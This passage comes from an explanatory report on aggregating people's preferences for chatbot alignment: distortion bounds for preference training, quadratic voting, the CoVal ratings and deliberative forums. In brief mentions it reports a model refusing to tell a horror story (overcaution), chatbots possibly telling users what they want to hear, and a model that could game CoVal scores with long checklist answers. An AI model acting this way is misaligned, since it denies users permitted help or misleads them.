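How much these scores reflect intensity depends on how reliably people choose the answer they rate higher. If everyone in the invented group always does so, A has the best Borda score. Suppose instead that they choose according to the formula, with β at 4.6 and utilities equal to their ratings divided by ten. B then comes first, winning 57% of its comparisons, against 49% for C and 44% for A. This happens because the 55, who like A only a little more than B, choose B over A 39% of the time, while the 45 choose A over B only 9% of the time. The result reflects how strongly people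 feel because their choices are inconsistent, and an organiser might be tempted to filter that inconsistency out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A developer could then tell an answer that everyone finds tolerable from one that people either love or hate.

### How bad the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. With a large number of possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

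(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.6 this is 2.34, so even the best method might deliver less than half of the available average utility. The proof extends the medical example to many answers. A small group cares intensely about one special answer, everyone else slightly prefers every other answer, and every pair of answers ties. Any method can only guess which answer is special, and with enough answers the guess is nearly always wrong.

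The bound rises with β. When people choose more reliably, their choices contain less information about how strongly they care, so the guarantee gets worse. Noisier choices give a better guarantee, but developers need more of them to measure the win rates accurately.

The next table gives approximate results for large β and unlimited data. Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the table shows the results with and without a limit.

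| Training method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | β / 2 | β / 2 |
| Nash learning | β / 2 | β / 2 |
| Standard preference training | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound at all |

The last row also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

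Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot through a game instead of scoring answers. Two players each choose an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins by the margin of votes. The chatbot learns a mixture of answers that no opponent can expect to beat. Among the 23 voters whose majority preferences formed a cycle, X beat Y by one vote, Y beat Z by three and Z beat X by seven, so the chatbot would give X 3/11 of the time, Y 7/11 and Z 1/11. If one answer beats every other head to head, the chatbot always gives that answer. In the invented group, that answer is B if people choose noisily but A if they always choose the answer they rate higher. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but it can still favour a majority's choice when that majority hardly cares.

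The exponential loss under standard training comes from a more unusual situation. In this version of Gölz and colleagues' example, 100 people judge three answers, and β is again 4.6.

| Answer | Utility for 96 people | Utility for 4 people | Average utility | Wins against the expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Basic | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

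Suppose nearly all comparisons involve the expert answer. The niche answer then scores slightly higher than the basic one, because its four supporters choose it almost every time. This wouldn't matter if the chatbot could learn to give the expert answer, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never writes the expert answer, and the limit on training prevents it from doing so much more often, the real choice is between the other two. Standard training favours the niche answer, although the basic one would give people about five times as much utility on average.

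### The 2026 reply

In this example, the comparisons are full of an answer that the model rarely writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this kind of mismatch causes the exponential loss, and that the loss isn't inherent to standard training. They analyse a version of that training with reward clipping, which caps the scores. If answers appear in the comparisons as often as in the starting model's output, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches the best possible method up to a constant factor.

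If an answer's frequency in the comparisons differs from its frequency in the model's output, distortion is roughly proportional to β × B in what *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls a representative case. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. That logarithm is 4.6 for an answer 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, and 9.2 for one 10,000 times as common. The paper's lay summary explains that the loss therefore stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

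The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues looked for the worst case under any mismatch. They noted that their exponential example depended on a large mismatch, and left the matched case open. The reply makes standard training look much safer for average utility, but it doesn't recover the intensity that single choices leave out, so the lower bound of about β / 2 still applies.

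Developers can keep the mismatch small by taking the answers for comparison from the model they intend to train. This may conflict with deliberately varying the answers to remedy missing options, as Meta's Community Alignment dataset does, because varied answers are unlike the model's usual output. Public leaderboards face a related problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' choices between two anonymous responses. It uses the same statistical method and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model might therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

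### Getting more from comparisons

A little more information from each person can help a great deal. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of people make up the population. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can serve a similar purpose, and the time they take to decide may also indicate how strongly they care.

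The developer has to record which choices came from the same person and use a method that takes this information into account. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to Borda and Nash learning no matter how many comparisons each person makes, because both methods use only the pooled win rates.

Knowing the types of people also lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who values equality would prefer the first. A developer can't make that choice from a single comparison per person, because a population split between strong opposing preferences gives the same even result as one that doesn't care.

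Another approach is to let a chatbot respond differently to different groups of users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) design a training method that does this using one comparison per person, even when the groups overlap. They prove that every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model can give, the group's loss can almost disappear.

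The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one choice from each person, always for the coffee with the higher rating, and then used other people's ratings to measure the loss in six groups. The average loss ratio of the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Training for the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

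The theory offers no guarantee when people choose so reliably, so a ratio of 1.28 suggests that results with real preferences can be much better than the worst case. But coffee is a mild test, and opinions about abortion or drug advice may be more polarised. A second test used ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?", but these came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing different personas, not from people. The method also requires developers to define groups in advance from information about users, so it can't specifically protect a minority position whose holders share no recorded trait.

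### Ratings and exaggeration

Organisers can ask people to rate each option instead of inferring from their choices how strongly they care, although the same number may not mean the same thing to everyone. Ratings also don't force people to trade one option off against another, so people can call everything important, as most did on PRISM's sliders.

An analyst can correct for generous raters by subtracting each person's average from their ratings, and for extreme raters by dividing by the spread of their ratings. But these corrections also remove real differences. If one person cares strongly about all ten principles in a survey and another is mildly in favour of them all, subtracting their averages makes them look the same.

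One person who exaggerates can shift the mean more in a small group than in a large one. If 100 people rate a principle and one of them reports 10 instead of an honest 6, the mean rises by 0.04. In a group of ten, it rises by 0.4. Exaggeration is most harmful when only one side does it, because the result then reflects who was willing to misreport.

People can manipulate comparisons too, by choosing an answer they like less to steer a model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions the Median-of-MLEs, a training method designed to make this largely pointless. As the name suggests, it takes the median, which resists exaggeration, of statistical estimates of people's preferences.

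### Votes from a limited budget

In cumulative voting, each person gets a fixed number of points and divides them among the options as they like, so exaggerating support for one option leaves fewer points for the others. Someone with 16 points can put all of them on one principle or one point on each of 16. Participants have to decide what matters most, but they also have a reason to put everything on a single principle, and their votes then show little about the rest of their views.

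Quadratic voting makes concentration more expensive. Each participant gets a budget of credits, and n votes on the same question cost n² credits.

| Votes on one question | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

With 16 credits, a participant can cast four votes on one principle, two votes on each of four principles, or one vote on each of 16. Each extra vote on the same principle takes more credits than the last, which is meant to make votes proportional to how strongly people care. Participants should keep adding votes to a principle until the next vote is worth less to them than the credits it requires, and someone who cares twice as much should cast about twice as many votes.

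Suppose 60 people oppose a principle and cast one vote each, while 40 support it and cast four each. The principle passes by 160 votes to 60, although a majority opposes it. Each supporter has spent 16 credits and each opponent one. Under cumulative voting, the same spending would have given the supporters 640 votes, so the quadratic price limits how far a determined minority can outvote others. The opponents could have won with 180 votes if each had been willing to spend nine credits on three votes.

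Everyone has the same budget, so calling everything vital gives a person no extra influence, and someone who does care more than others about every question can't show it. The votes measure how much a principle matters compared with the other items on the ballot. If the organisers add a principle that the 40 care about even more, those people may move their credits to it, and the first principle could fail without anyone changing their mind about it.

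Near-duplicates are a problem here too. A participant who spends 16 credits on one principle gets four votes. If the list contains four versions of that principle, the participant can spend four credits on each and cast two votes for each, giving the idea eight votes if the organisers later merge the versions. Participants can also gain by trading. Two people who each care about a different principle would normally cast four votes for their own. If they instead each spend eight credits on each principle, and the system allows fractions of a vote, each principle gets 2 × √8, or about 5.7 votes.

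The experiments comparing quadratic voting with agreement scales and ranked ballots are about budgets and public policy. They are weak evidence about chatbots, because people may find it harder to set priorities among unfamiliar, overlapping principles than among spending proposals.

### CoVal: ratings of what an answer should do

OpenAI has asked people how strongly they care about aspects of a chatbot's behaviour without limiting them to a budget. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of which qualities people want in particular answers and how much they care about each. The data come from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who also took part in OpenAI's earlier study of its written rules.

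Each participant saw up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where OpenAI's rules leave room for disagreement. For each request, they ranked four possible answers. They then saw six criteria that an answer might meet, such as presenting arguments on both sides, and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the model should do this, a negative rating meant it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. They could also write and rate criteria of their own, but nobody else saw these.

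The ratings show which features participants want in the answer to one request. But the supplied criteria may have influenced what participants thought about, and they wrote their own criteria only after seeing the four answers.

After using language models to remove unclear, irrelevant and contradictory criteria, the researchers had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria, or 15.4 per request on average. They call this collection CoVal-full. An answer's score on it is the sum of the weights of all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest score achievable for that request. The weight of each criterion is:

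Weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but it takes 16 times as many raters to double the weight. If one person writes a criterion and rates it +10, its weight is 10. If 16 people give another criterion an average of +4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. The next table shows how other formulas would treat the same two criteria.

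| The mean rating is multiplied by | One person, +10 | Sixteen people, average +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **10** | 4 |
| Fourth root of the number of raters (CoVal) | **10** | 8 |
| Square root of the number of raters | 10 | **16** |
| Number of raters | 10 | **64** |

CoVal's formula lets an individual's strong opinion count, which could preserve a concern that nobody else thought of. But it can't distinguish such a concern from an eccentric demand, because only the author rated it. Exaggerating also has far more effect when the author is the only rater. Raising a rating from 5 to 10 then adds 5 to the criterion's weight, compared with about 0.6 when there are 16 raters.

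Criteria from individual participants can together outweigh the supplied ones. If six of the 15 or so criteria for a request were supplied, about nine came from individual participants. Nine rated +10 would have a combined weight of 90, compared with 24 for six supplied criteria that averaged +4 among 16 people.

The mean also hides strong disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if all 16 had been indifferent. The score doesn't reflect these conflicts, though other researchers can find them in the individual ratings, which remain in the data.

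### From fifteen criteria to four

Many criteria in the full set contradict each other, so an answer often can't satisfy them all. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with help from a language model and human reviewers. They rewrote criteria with negative ratings as positive instructions, merged those that expressed the same idea and adjusted their ratings. For each request, they then selected up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of requests have four criteria, and the rest have two or three.

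In one example they published, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full set contains a criterion that the chatbot should make a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone and not scold the user. Both have positive average ratings. The core set contains a legal warning, a challenge to sexist stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and a ban on suggesting men-only job adverts, but neither of those two criteria. It therefore omits the participants' disagreement about whether the chatbot should pass moral judgment.

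Merging criteria can also change the opinion behind them. For a question about whether a universal basic income (UBI) would help the US economy, one criterion was that the model should take seriously the possibility that a UBI would discourage work. The corresponding core criterion is that the model should discuss work incentives, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives". A participant who wanted the model to take this drawback seriously might not have wanted it to explain how to avoid the drawback.

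Ratings help determine which criteria enter the core set, but not how much each one counts. An answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, so a criterion with an average rating of +9 counts the same as one with +4. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A minority's strongest demand is likely to be left out if it conflicts with a more popular one.

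### Testing the scores

The researchers tested whether these scores predict which answers people prefer. For 140 of the requests, they took the answer that participants had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it in two ways. One rewrite added qualities from the criteria, while the other only aimed to be more helpful and clear. Then 982 people ranked the original answer and the two rewrites. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new participants from 31 countries.

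| Test | Full set | Core set |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices that match the scores | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| Agreement with the crowd's ranking of the three answers | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with the crowd's ranking of the original four answers | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Guessing would give 50% or 0.5 in each row. The first row leaves out ties. It covers both returning and new participants, so the criteria appear to carry over to people who didn't write them. The second row is higher because it compares the scores with the average ranking. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A matches the group's overall preference on that pair but not the preferences of the other 40%. The scores were most reliable when the gap between two answers was large.

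The third row is surprisingly low, given that the people who ranked the original answers also wrote many of the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers were too different for a direct comparison. In the later test, one answer had been written to meet the criteria. Adding the requested details may also have made it longer, and people in PRISM tended to favour longer answers, so length could explain part of the agreement.

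The core set matched the crowd as well as the full set did, and the two sets ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time. The extra criteria and the weights therefore did not visibly improve prediction. But this doesn't show that they are unimportant to minorities, because the test measures agreement with the crowd's average ranking or with individual choices that the majority dominates. A criterion that matters a great deal to 5% of people could be missing from the core set without much effect on either measure.

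Hitzig and colleagues also scored five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models. All scored well above 50%, and the versions that reason before answering did better than those that reply directly. An internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. Because each score breaks down into criteria, a developer can see why two models' scores differ, or remove a criterion they consider inappropriate and check whether the models' ranking changes.

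The researchers advise against treating the scores as a general measure of quality. A model trained to maximise them could learn to work through a checklist at great length. A different formula would reward different behaviour. Someone who wants to protect widely shared concerns could replace the fourth root with a square root. Someone worried about minorities with strong views might report the strongest objections separately instead of including them in an average.

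## Surveys that include information and discussion

CoVal's participants worked alone and judged each answer using what they already knew about the subject. Other organisers first give people information and let them talk to each other, which can change their opinions.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. It surveys a sample of the public before and after balanced information and moderated discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe the online version that Stanford University runs:

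1. Polling firms recruit people who together resemble the population. The organisers pay them, and choose at random who will join the discussions and who will belong to a control group.
2. Everyone completes a first survey before seeing any other material. They answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10 or choose "no opinion".
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
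4. They join small groups, put together at random and usually with 5 to 12 members. An automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal.
5. The groups write and rank questions for a panel of experts, who speak in a session for all participants.
6. Participants complete the survey again after the last session. So does the control group, which has had neither the briefing nor the discussions.

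*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the aim of such surveys as finding out what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. An ordinary poll estimates what the public thinks now. Suppose 40% of the public would let a chatbot use earlier conversations to personalise its replies, and a forum where participants read a briefing and question experts raises their support from 40% to 60%. A developer who follows the higher figure can argue that it rests on better reasons. But most of the chatbot's users have done neither, and most of them still oppose the practice.

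The whole public never goes through such a process, so nobody can check directly what it would think afterwards. The second survey measures what one sample thought after one briefing, one panel and one set of discussions.

### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

In October 2023, Meta sponsored a deliberative poll about the principles that should guide chatbots. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research and consulting organisation, designed and ran it with Stanford. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024), 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, written for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) says the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit.

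Hewitt and colleagues list the wording of 34 proposals. Many set conditions that a short principle would leave out. On personalisation, for example, participants separately rated whether a chatbot should use past conversations without telling the user, only if the user knows, or only if the user can also view and delete the history. Other proposals distinguished between types of chatbot. One was that chatbots meant for information should favour predictable answers, and another was that those meant for amusement should favour edgy ones. The principle against scary content in Collective Constitutional AI made no such distinction, and the resulting model refused to tell a horror story.

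The news report *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* gives one before-and-after result for the United States. Before the forum, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards more than 50% did. In a sample of this size, about four people make up a percentage point, so a few changed answers could move the figure past 50%. The change in participants' answers also means little without a comparison with the change in the control group.

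Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum covered how AI agents should interact with users and offer them proactive, personalised experiences. Meta reports a sample of 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### How opinions moved

Goyal and colleagues compared participants in the 2023 forum with its control group of 1,094 people on 44 questions. They also analysed a larger Meta forum from 2022 on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds.

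Kendall's rank correlation shows whether people changed places relative to each other between the two surveys or all shifted together. It is the share of pairs in which the person who gave the higher rating in the first survey still did so in the second, minus the share in which the order swapped. It equals 1 if nobody changes places, even if everyone becomes more favourable by the same amount. The median across questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which corresponds to swaps in about 34% and 31% of pairs.

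| 2023 forum | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that swapped order | 34% | 31% |
| Median change in the variance of ratings | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance fell by more than 10% | 20 of 44 | 6 of 44 |
| Questions on which variance rose | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 9.2%, 5.9% | 8.3%, 8.2% |

Participants changed places more than the control group on 41 of the 44 questions, so the effect is consistent. It is also small. Nearly a third of pairs swapped order when people simply answered the survey twice, and the forum added about three pairs in every hundred. (Some swaps mean only that two people gave equal ratings in one of the surveys, because the researchers broke ties at random.)

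Goyal and colleagues take the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than drifting together towards the average. The briefing may instead have changed how people understood the questions. Someone who learns what personalisation involves may give a different rating without changing their mind about privacy.

The control group matters even more for judging agreement, because its ratings also moved closer together even though its members had discussed nothing. Without it, the organisers might have credited the forum with the whole 9.3% fall in variance.

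In the 2022 forum, the variance of answers rose on 28 of 71 questions among participants but on only two in the control group, so discussion can leave people further apart. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation. About half reported that polarisation increased, and about half that it decreased.

The last row of the table suggests that a forum helps people form opinions, which is relevant to the problem of non-attitudes. These new opinions don't affect the other rows, because those rows include only people who gave a number in both surveys.

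### What convergence can hide

When ratings move closer together, the minority may have given up its view, or both sides may have moved. Suppose eight people begin in favour of a proposal and two begin against it.

| | Each of the eight | Each of the two | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| After, if only the minority moves | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
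| After, if both sides move | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

The spread halves and no pair changes order whether only the minority moves or both sides do, so neither measure can distinguish the two outcomes. But support for the proposal rises in the first case and falls in the second. An organiser who wants to know what happened to the minority has to follow its members from one survey to the next.

Goyal and colleagues didn't separately analyse people who began in the minority, but they did measure whether people with unusually high or low ratings moved towards the average. The correlation was slightly stronger among 2023 forum participants (0.564) than in the control group (0.526). Much of this movement is probably noise, because anyone who gives an extreme rating by chance is likely to give a more ordinary one next time. If everyone picked random numbers in both surveys, the correlation would be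 about 0.71.

### Information, discussion and repeated questions

The control groups in Meta's forums received neither the briefing nor the discussions, so they can't show which of the two changed people's opinions. Two experiments with other designs offer some evidence.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to a chatbot about proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. Each person discussed one topic with one of six models for about ten minutes. A control group talked to the same models about travel. Where a deliberative poll had raised average support for a proposal, the chatbot conversations tended to raise it too. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Facts and arguments may therefore produce some of the average shift even when people don't meet anyone who disagrees with them.

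The conversations did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had fallen by about 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear. However, the increase in spread didn't differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some of the fall in the polls may have come from asking people twice, as it did in Meta's control groups.

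*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about discussion itself. Its 1,173 American participants read a short, neutral text about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, before giving their first rating, so the text can't explain later changes. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked them about their reasons and the opposing view, some wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone gave a second rating, discussed the policy in an anonymous text chat with two other people, and then gave a third rating.

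| Activity before the discussion | Average change during the activity | Average change from first to last rating | Narrowing of the gap within groups during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Reflection with a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

All the figures are points on a seven-point scale, and the gap is the distance between a group's two most extreme ratings. The video was unrelated to the policies, so the change of 0.24 gives an idea of how much people's ratings vary when they answer again a few minutes later. The same people moved by 0.70 during the discussion, which suggests that talking to others had a real effect. A firmer conclusion would require a group that gave all three ratings without any discussion.

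Participants who reflected with the chatbot changed their views more before the discussion and less during it (0.55), and the total change was about the same for everyone. Pressure from the group can't explain the changes they made before meeting it. This suggests that private thought could have produced some of the change that other participants made during discussion. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on citizens' juries that found a similar pattern, with attitudes shifting more while people studied and reflected alone than during the formal discussions.

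The chatbot also improved the quality of discussion by 0.31 standard deviations, measured by an index of giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection had no detectable effect on quality, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The same language model served as the reflection partner and scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards a style it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another model and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

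The gap also narrowed most in groups that had talked to the chatbot, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper consensus. But a narrower gap doesn't show whose views changed. In a group of three with one dissenter, the gap could narrow because the dissenter gave in.

### The influence of the briefing

A briefing can steer the result through what it includes, how it words the arguments and which options it presents as serious. This is especially concerning when a company pays for a forum about its own products. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence, but acknowledge that experts must select the material and that no selection is free of bias.

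Stanford's process has some safeguards. The briefing gives arguments on both sides, experts with competing views sit on the panel, and participants write the questions. These safeguards make one-sided material less likely, but they don't measure its effect. Organisers could measure it by giving randomly chosen groups briefings from different authors. If the groups ended up with similar opinions, the result would be much more convincing.

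In both the chatbot experiment and the citizens' juries, opinions moved while people were learning or thinking without a group. This suggests that the briefing itself influences opinions and that people are not mainly responding to each other. A developer should therefore publish the briefing together with the results.

### Who speaks and who persuades

Confident speakers can dominate a discussion, and others may go along without being convinced. Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of such influence in a 2021 deliberative poll, in which 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate policy and the economy in groups. Language models coded 6,232 statements as opposed, neutral or supportive (0, 1 or 2), and scored how new each one was and how well the speaker justified it.

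Groups that heard more support for a proposal became more favourable to it. The statistical model predicts that opinion in a group whose statements averaged 1.5 will move 0.8 points further towards the proposal, on the 0-to-10 scale, than in a group whose statements were neutral on average. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, while new points made no detectable difference.

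On average, 28% of group members said nothing about a given proposal. The 45-second limit stops anyone from speaking at length, but it doesn't make people join the queue to speak. Silent members also moved towards the view they heard, though somewhat less than the group as a whole.

Persuasion by good arguments would produce this pattern, but so could conformity. In a group with seven supporters and three opponents, listeners will probably hear more supportive statements even if both sides argue equally well. Goyal and colleagues adjusted for each group's initial opinion, but they warn that the results don't establish causes. The briefing could have changed people's minds before anyone spoke, and there was no control group. Their measure of justification also only records whether a statement includes examples or anecdotes, so a moving but misleading story would score well.

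Who is in a group can affect which opinions survive discussion. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, studied a citizens' committee that distributes arts funding in Winterthur, Switzerland. Its members had voted on the projects individually. At the final meeting, 35 of them discussed the projects, first in small groups of people who had voted alike and then in mixed groups.

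The mixed groups' choices closely followed the earlier votes. These groups often settled disagreements by counting sticky notes, so the discussion partly turned into another vote. The like-minded groups' choices differed more from the earlier votes. Of the 17 projects that the committee funded through discussion, seven were funded mainly because of the like-minded groups and three mainly because of the mixed ones. Discussing the options first with people who share their taste may help a minority put forward projects that would do badly in a general vote.

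Members were also more comfortable in the like-minded groups, where 76% said that decisions reflected their preferences, compared with 55% in the mixed groups. One member said that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say". However, the like-minded round always came first, so tiredness or the order of the rounds might explain some of the difference. Like-minded groups also carry a risk, because other research has found that people who already agree can become more extreme when they talk.

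### Collective dialogues on chatbot policy

Small groups are slow and expensive to organise. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) replaced them with written exchanges among hundreds of people. They used these exchanges to develop rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

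In a collective dialogue, participants learn about the issue and answer an open question in their own words. They then see some of the other answers, say whether they agree with each, and choose between pairs of them. No one can read every answer, so a statistical method estimates how each person would have voted on the ones they didn't see. In a live session, participants also learn how many people agree with their own answer and see a selection of representative ones.

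For each topic, the organisers used an opening dialogue to find answers with support across demographic groups, then used GPT-4 to help turn these answers into a draft. Experts revised the draft, members of the public commented on it in another dialogue, and a larger sample voted on the final version. Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, although the opening dialogue had only 200 to 300.

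Support for the finished rules was between 75% and 81% overall, and at least 70% in every group the researchers examined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. These figures measure approval of a text after people have learned about the issue. They don't show how many people changed their minds, or whether voters would have preferred a different text.

Broad support across demographic groups also doesn't guarantee that the process served people with minority opinions. Suppose 22% of the public think that an assistant should never discuss vaccines, and are spread evenly across ages, religions and parties. 78% of every group will then support rules that allow such discussion. Under this method, dissenters can still be heard because organisers can revise the draft to meet their concerns, and a "citizens' statement" lists the most widely shared reasons for and against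 the policy.

Agreement scores can be hard to interpret. On one screen of results from the vaccine dialogue, which had 273 participants, an estimated 55% agreed that the assistant should give people all the available information, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether. If both estimates are right, at least 10% of participants agreed with both statements. They may have found either approach acceptable, or they may not have had a firm view. The estimation method could also have pulled the scores towards each other.

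Telling people how many others agree with them can inform them, but it can also put pressure on those in the minority. Konya and colleagues call this sharing of totals a "convergent feedback loop" and treat it as an advantage. When people take part at different times, they still judge earlier answers but don't see the totals. Organisers could randomly assign people to the two versions to find out how much the totals affect opinion.

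### vTaiwan's workshop on AI rules

Pressure to conform may be stronger when people can watch each other's votes. Yang and Bachmann also describe a workshop on how Taiwan should regulate AI, held in December 2024 by vTaiwan, the project behind the Uber consultation. The organisers first ran an online consultation on Polis with 104 voters, then chose the five statements that divided these voters most. Three days after the online vote closed, 44 self-selected participants met in Taipei. They voted on each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different positions, and voted again. A screen displayed the votes.

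The largest shift Yang and Bachmann highlight was on the statement that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes. The average rose from −0.17 to 0.69, from slight opposition to support. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of voters changed their answer, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34.

Yang and Bachmann conclude that discussion reduced polarisation and built consensus, but their figures support this only modestly. Average opinion on the stereotypes statement moved a long way, but people still disagreed almost as much as before. The consensus index for that statement rose from 0.41 to 0.43. By the formula printed with the results, 1 / (1 + standard deviation), this means the standard deviation fell from about 1.44 to 1.33, on a scale where it can't exceed 2.

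The group was also very small. The 53.1% figure corresponds to 17 of 32 people, so about a quarter of attendees apparently didn't vote both times on that statement. The organisers collected no demographic data. The workshop also had no control group, so information, persuasion and repeated voting could all have contributed to the changes. Yang and Bachmann warn that seeing the results in real time may push people towards the prevailing view, and suggest making some votes secret. Participants said they had learned new perspectives (an average of 1.60 out of 2), but they could still have felt pressure to vote with the majority.

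### Judgments that a group makes together

In a deliberative poll, each person answers alone at the end and the organisers combine the answers. A group can instead agree on a joint answer. Mushkani used both methods in Street Review, another project with community organisations in Montréal. Twelve residents in three focus groups rated pictures of streets for accessibility, practicality, appearance and inclusivity. They first rated the pictures individually, then discussed them and recorded a joint rating.

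During the discussions, people sometimes reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised their earlier ratings, so the joint ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. Suppose three residents rate a street's accessibility at 8 and a fourth, who uses a wheelchair, rates it at 1. The average is 6.25. If the fourth resident points out a kerb without a ramp, the others might realise they had missed something important, and the group might settle on 2. If that resident says little, the group might settle on 8. A joint judgment can therefore give a minority's knowledge either much more weight than an average would or no weight.

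For this reason, Mushkani recommends that organisers keep the individual ratings, the reasons people give and any disagreement that remains. Street Review had only 12 participants, so it can show that group judgments sometimes differ from averages, but not how often or in which direction.

A group can also settle on a text instead of a number. Li and colleagues mention the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. This AI system mediates between participants to help them reach a consensus. People who endorse a statement drafted by an AI mediator may have changed their minds, may accept it as the best compromise on offer, or may interpret it differently from one another. In the invented example of a contested political question, supporters of answers A and C could both endorse the statement that a chatbot "should treat users' opinions with respect" and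 still disagree about whether it should give its own view. Asking each person privately to rate A, B and C before and after the mediation would show whether the statement reflected any change of opinion.

### Acceptance by people on the losing side

Every collective judgment will displease some people, however well the organisers run the process. Political scientists call these people's willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent". A developer might care about this as much as about agreement, because users who think a rule is fair may tolerate it even if they would have chosen another.

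*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing other people's experiences makes a difference. It asked 181 American crowdworkers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half could explore a map of other participants, arranged by their predicted support for the proposal, and listen to recordings of them talking about their lives. Separately, about half had given a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer. Everyone then saw a simulated decision, which always went against their vote.

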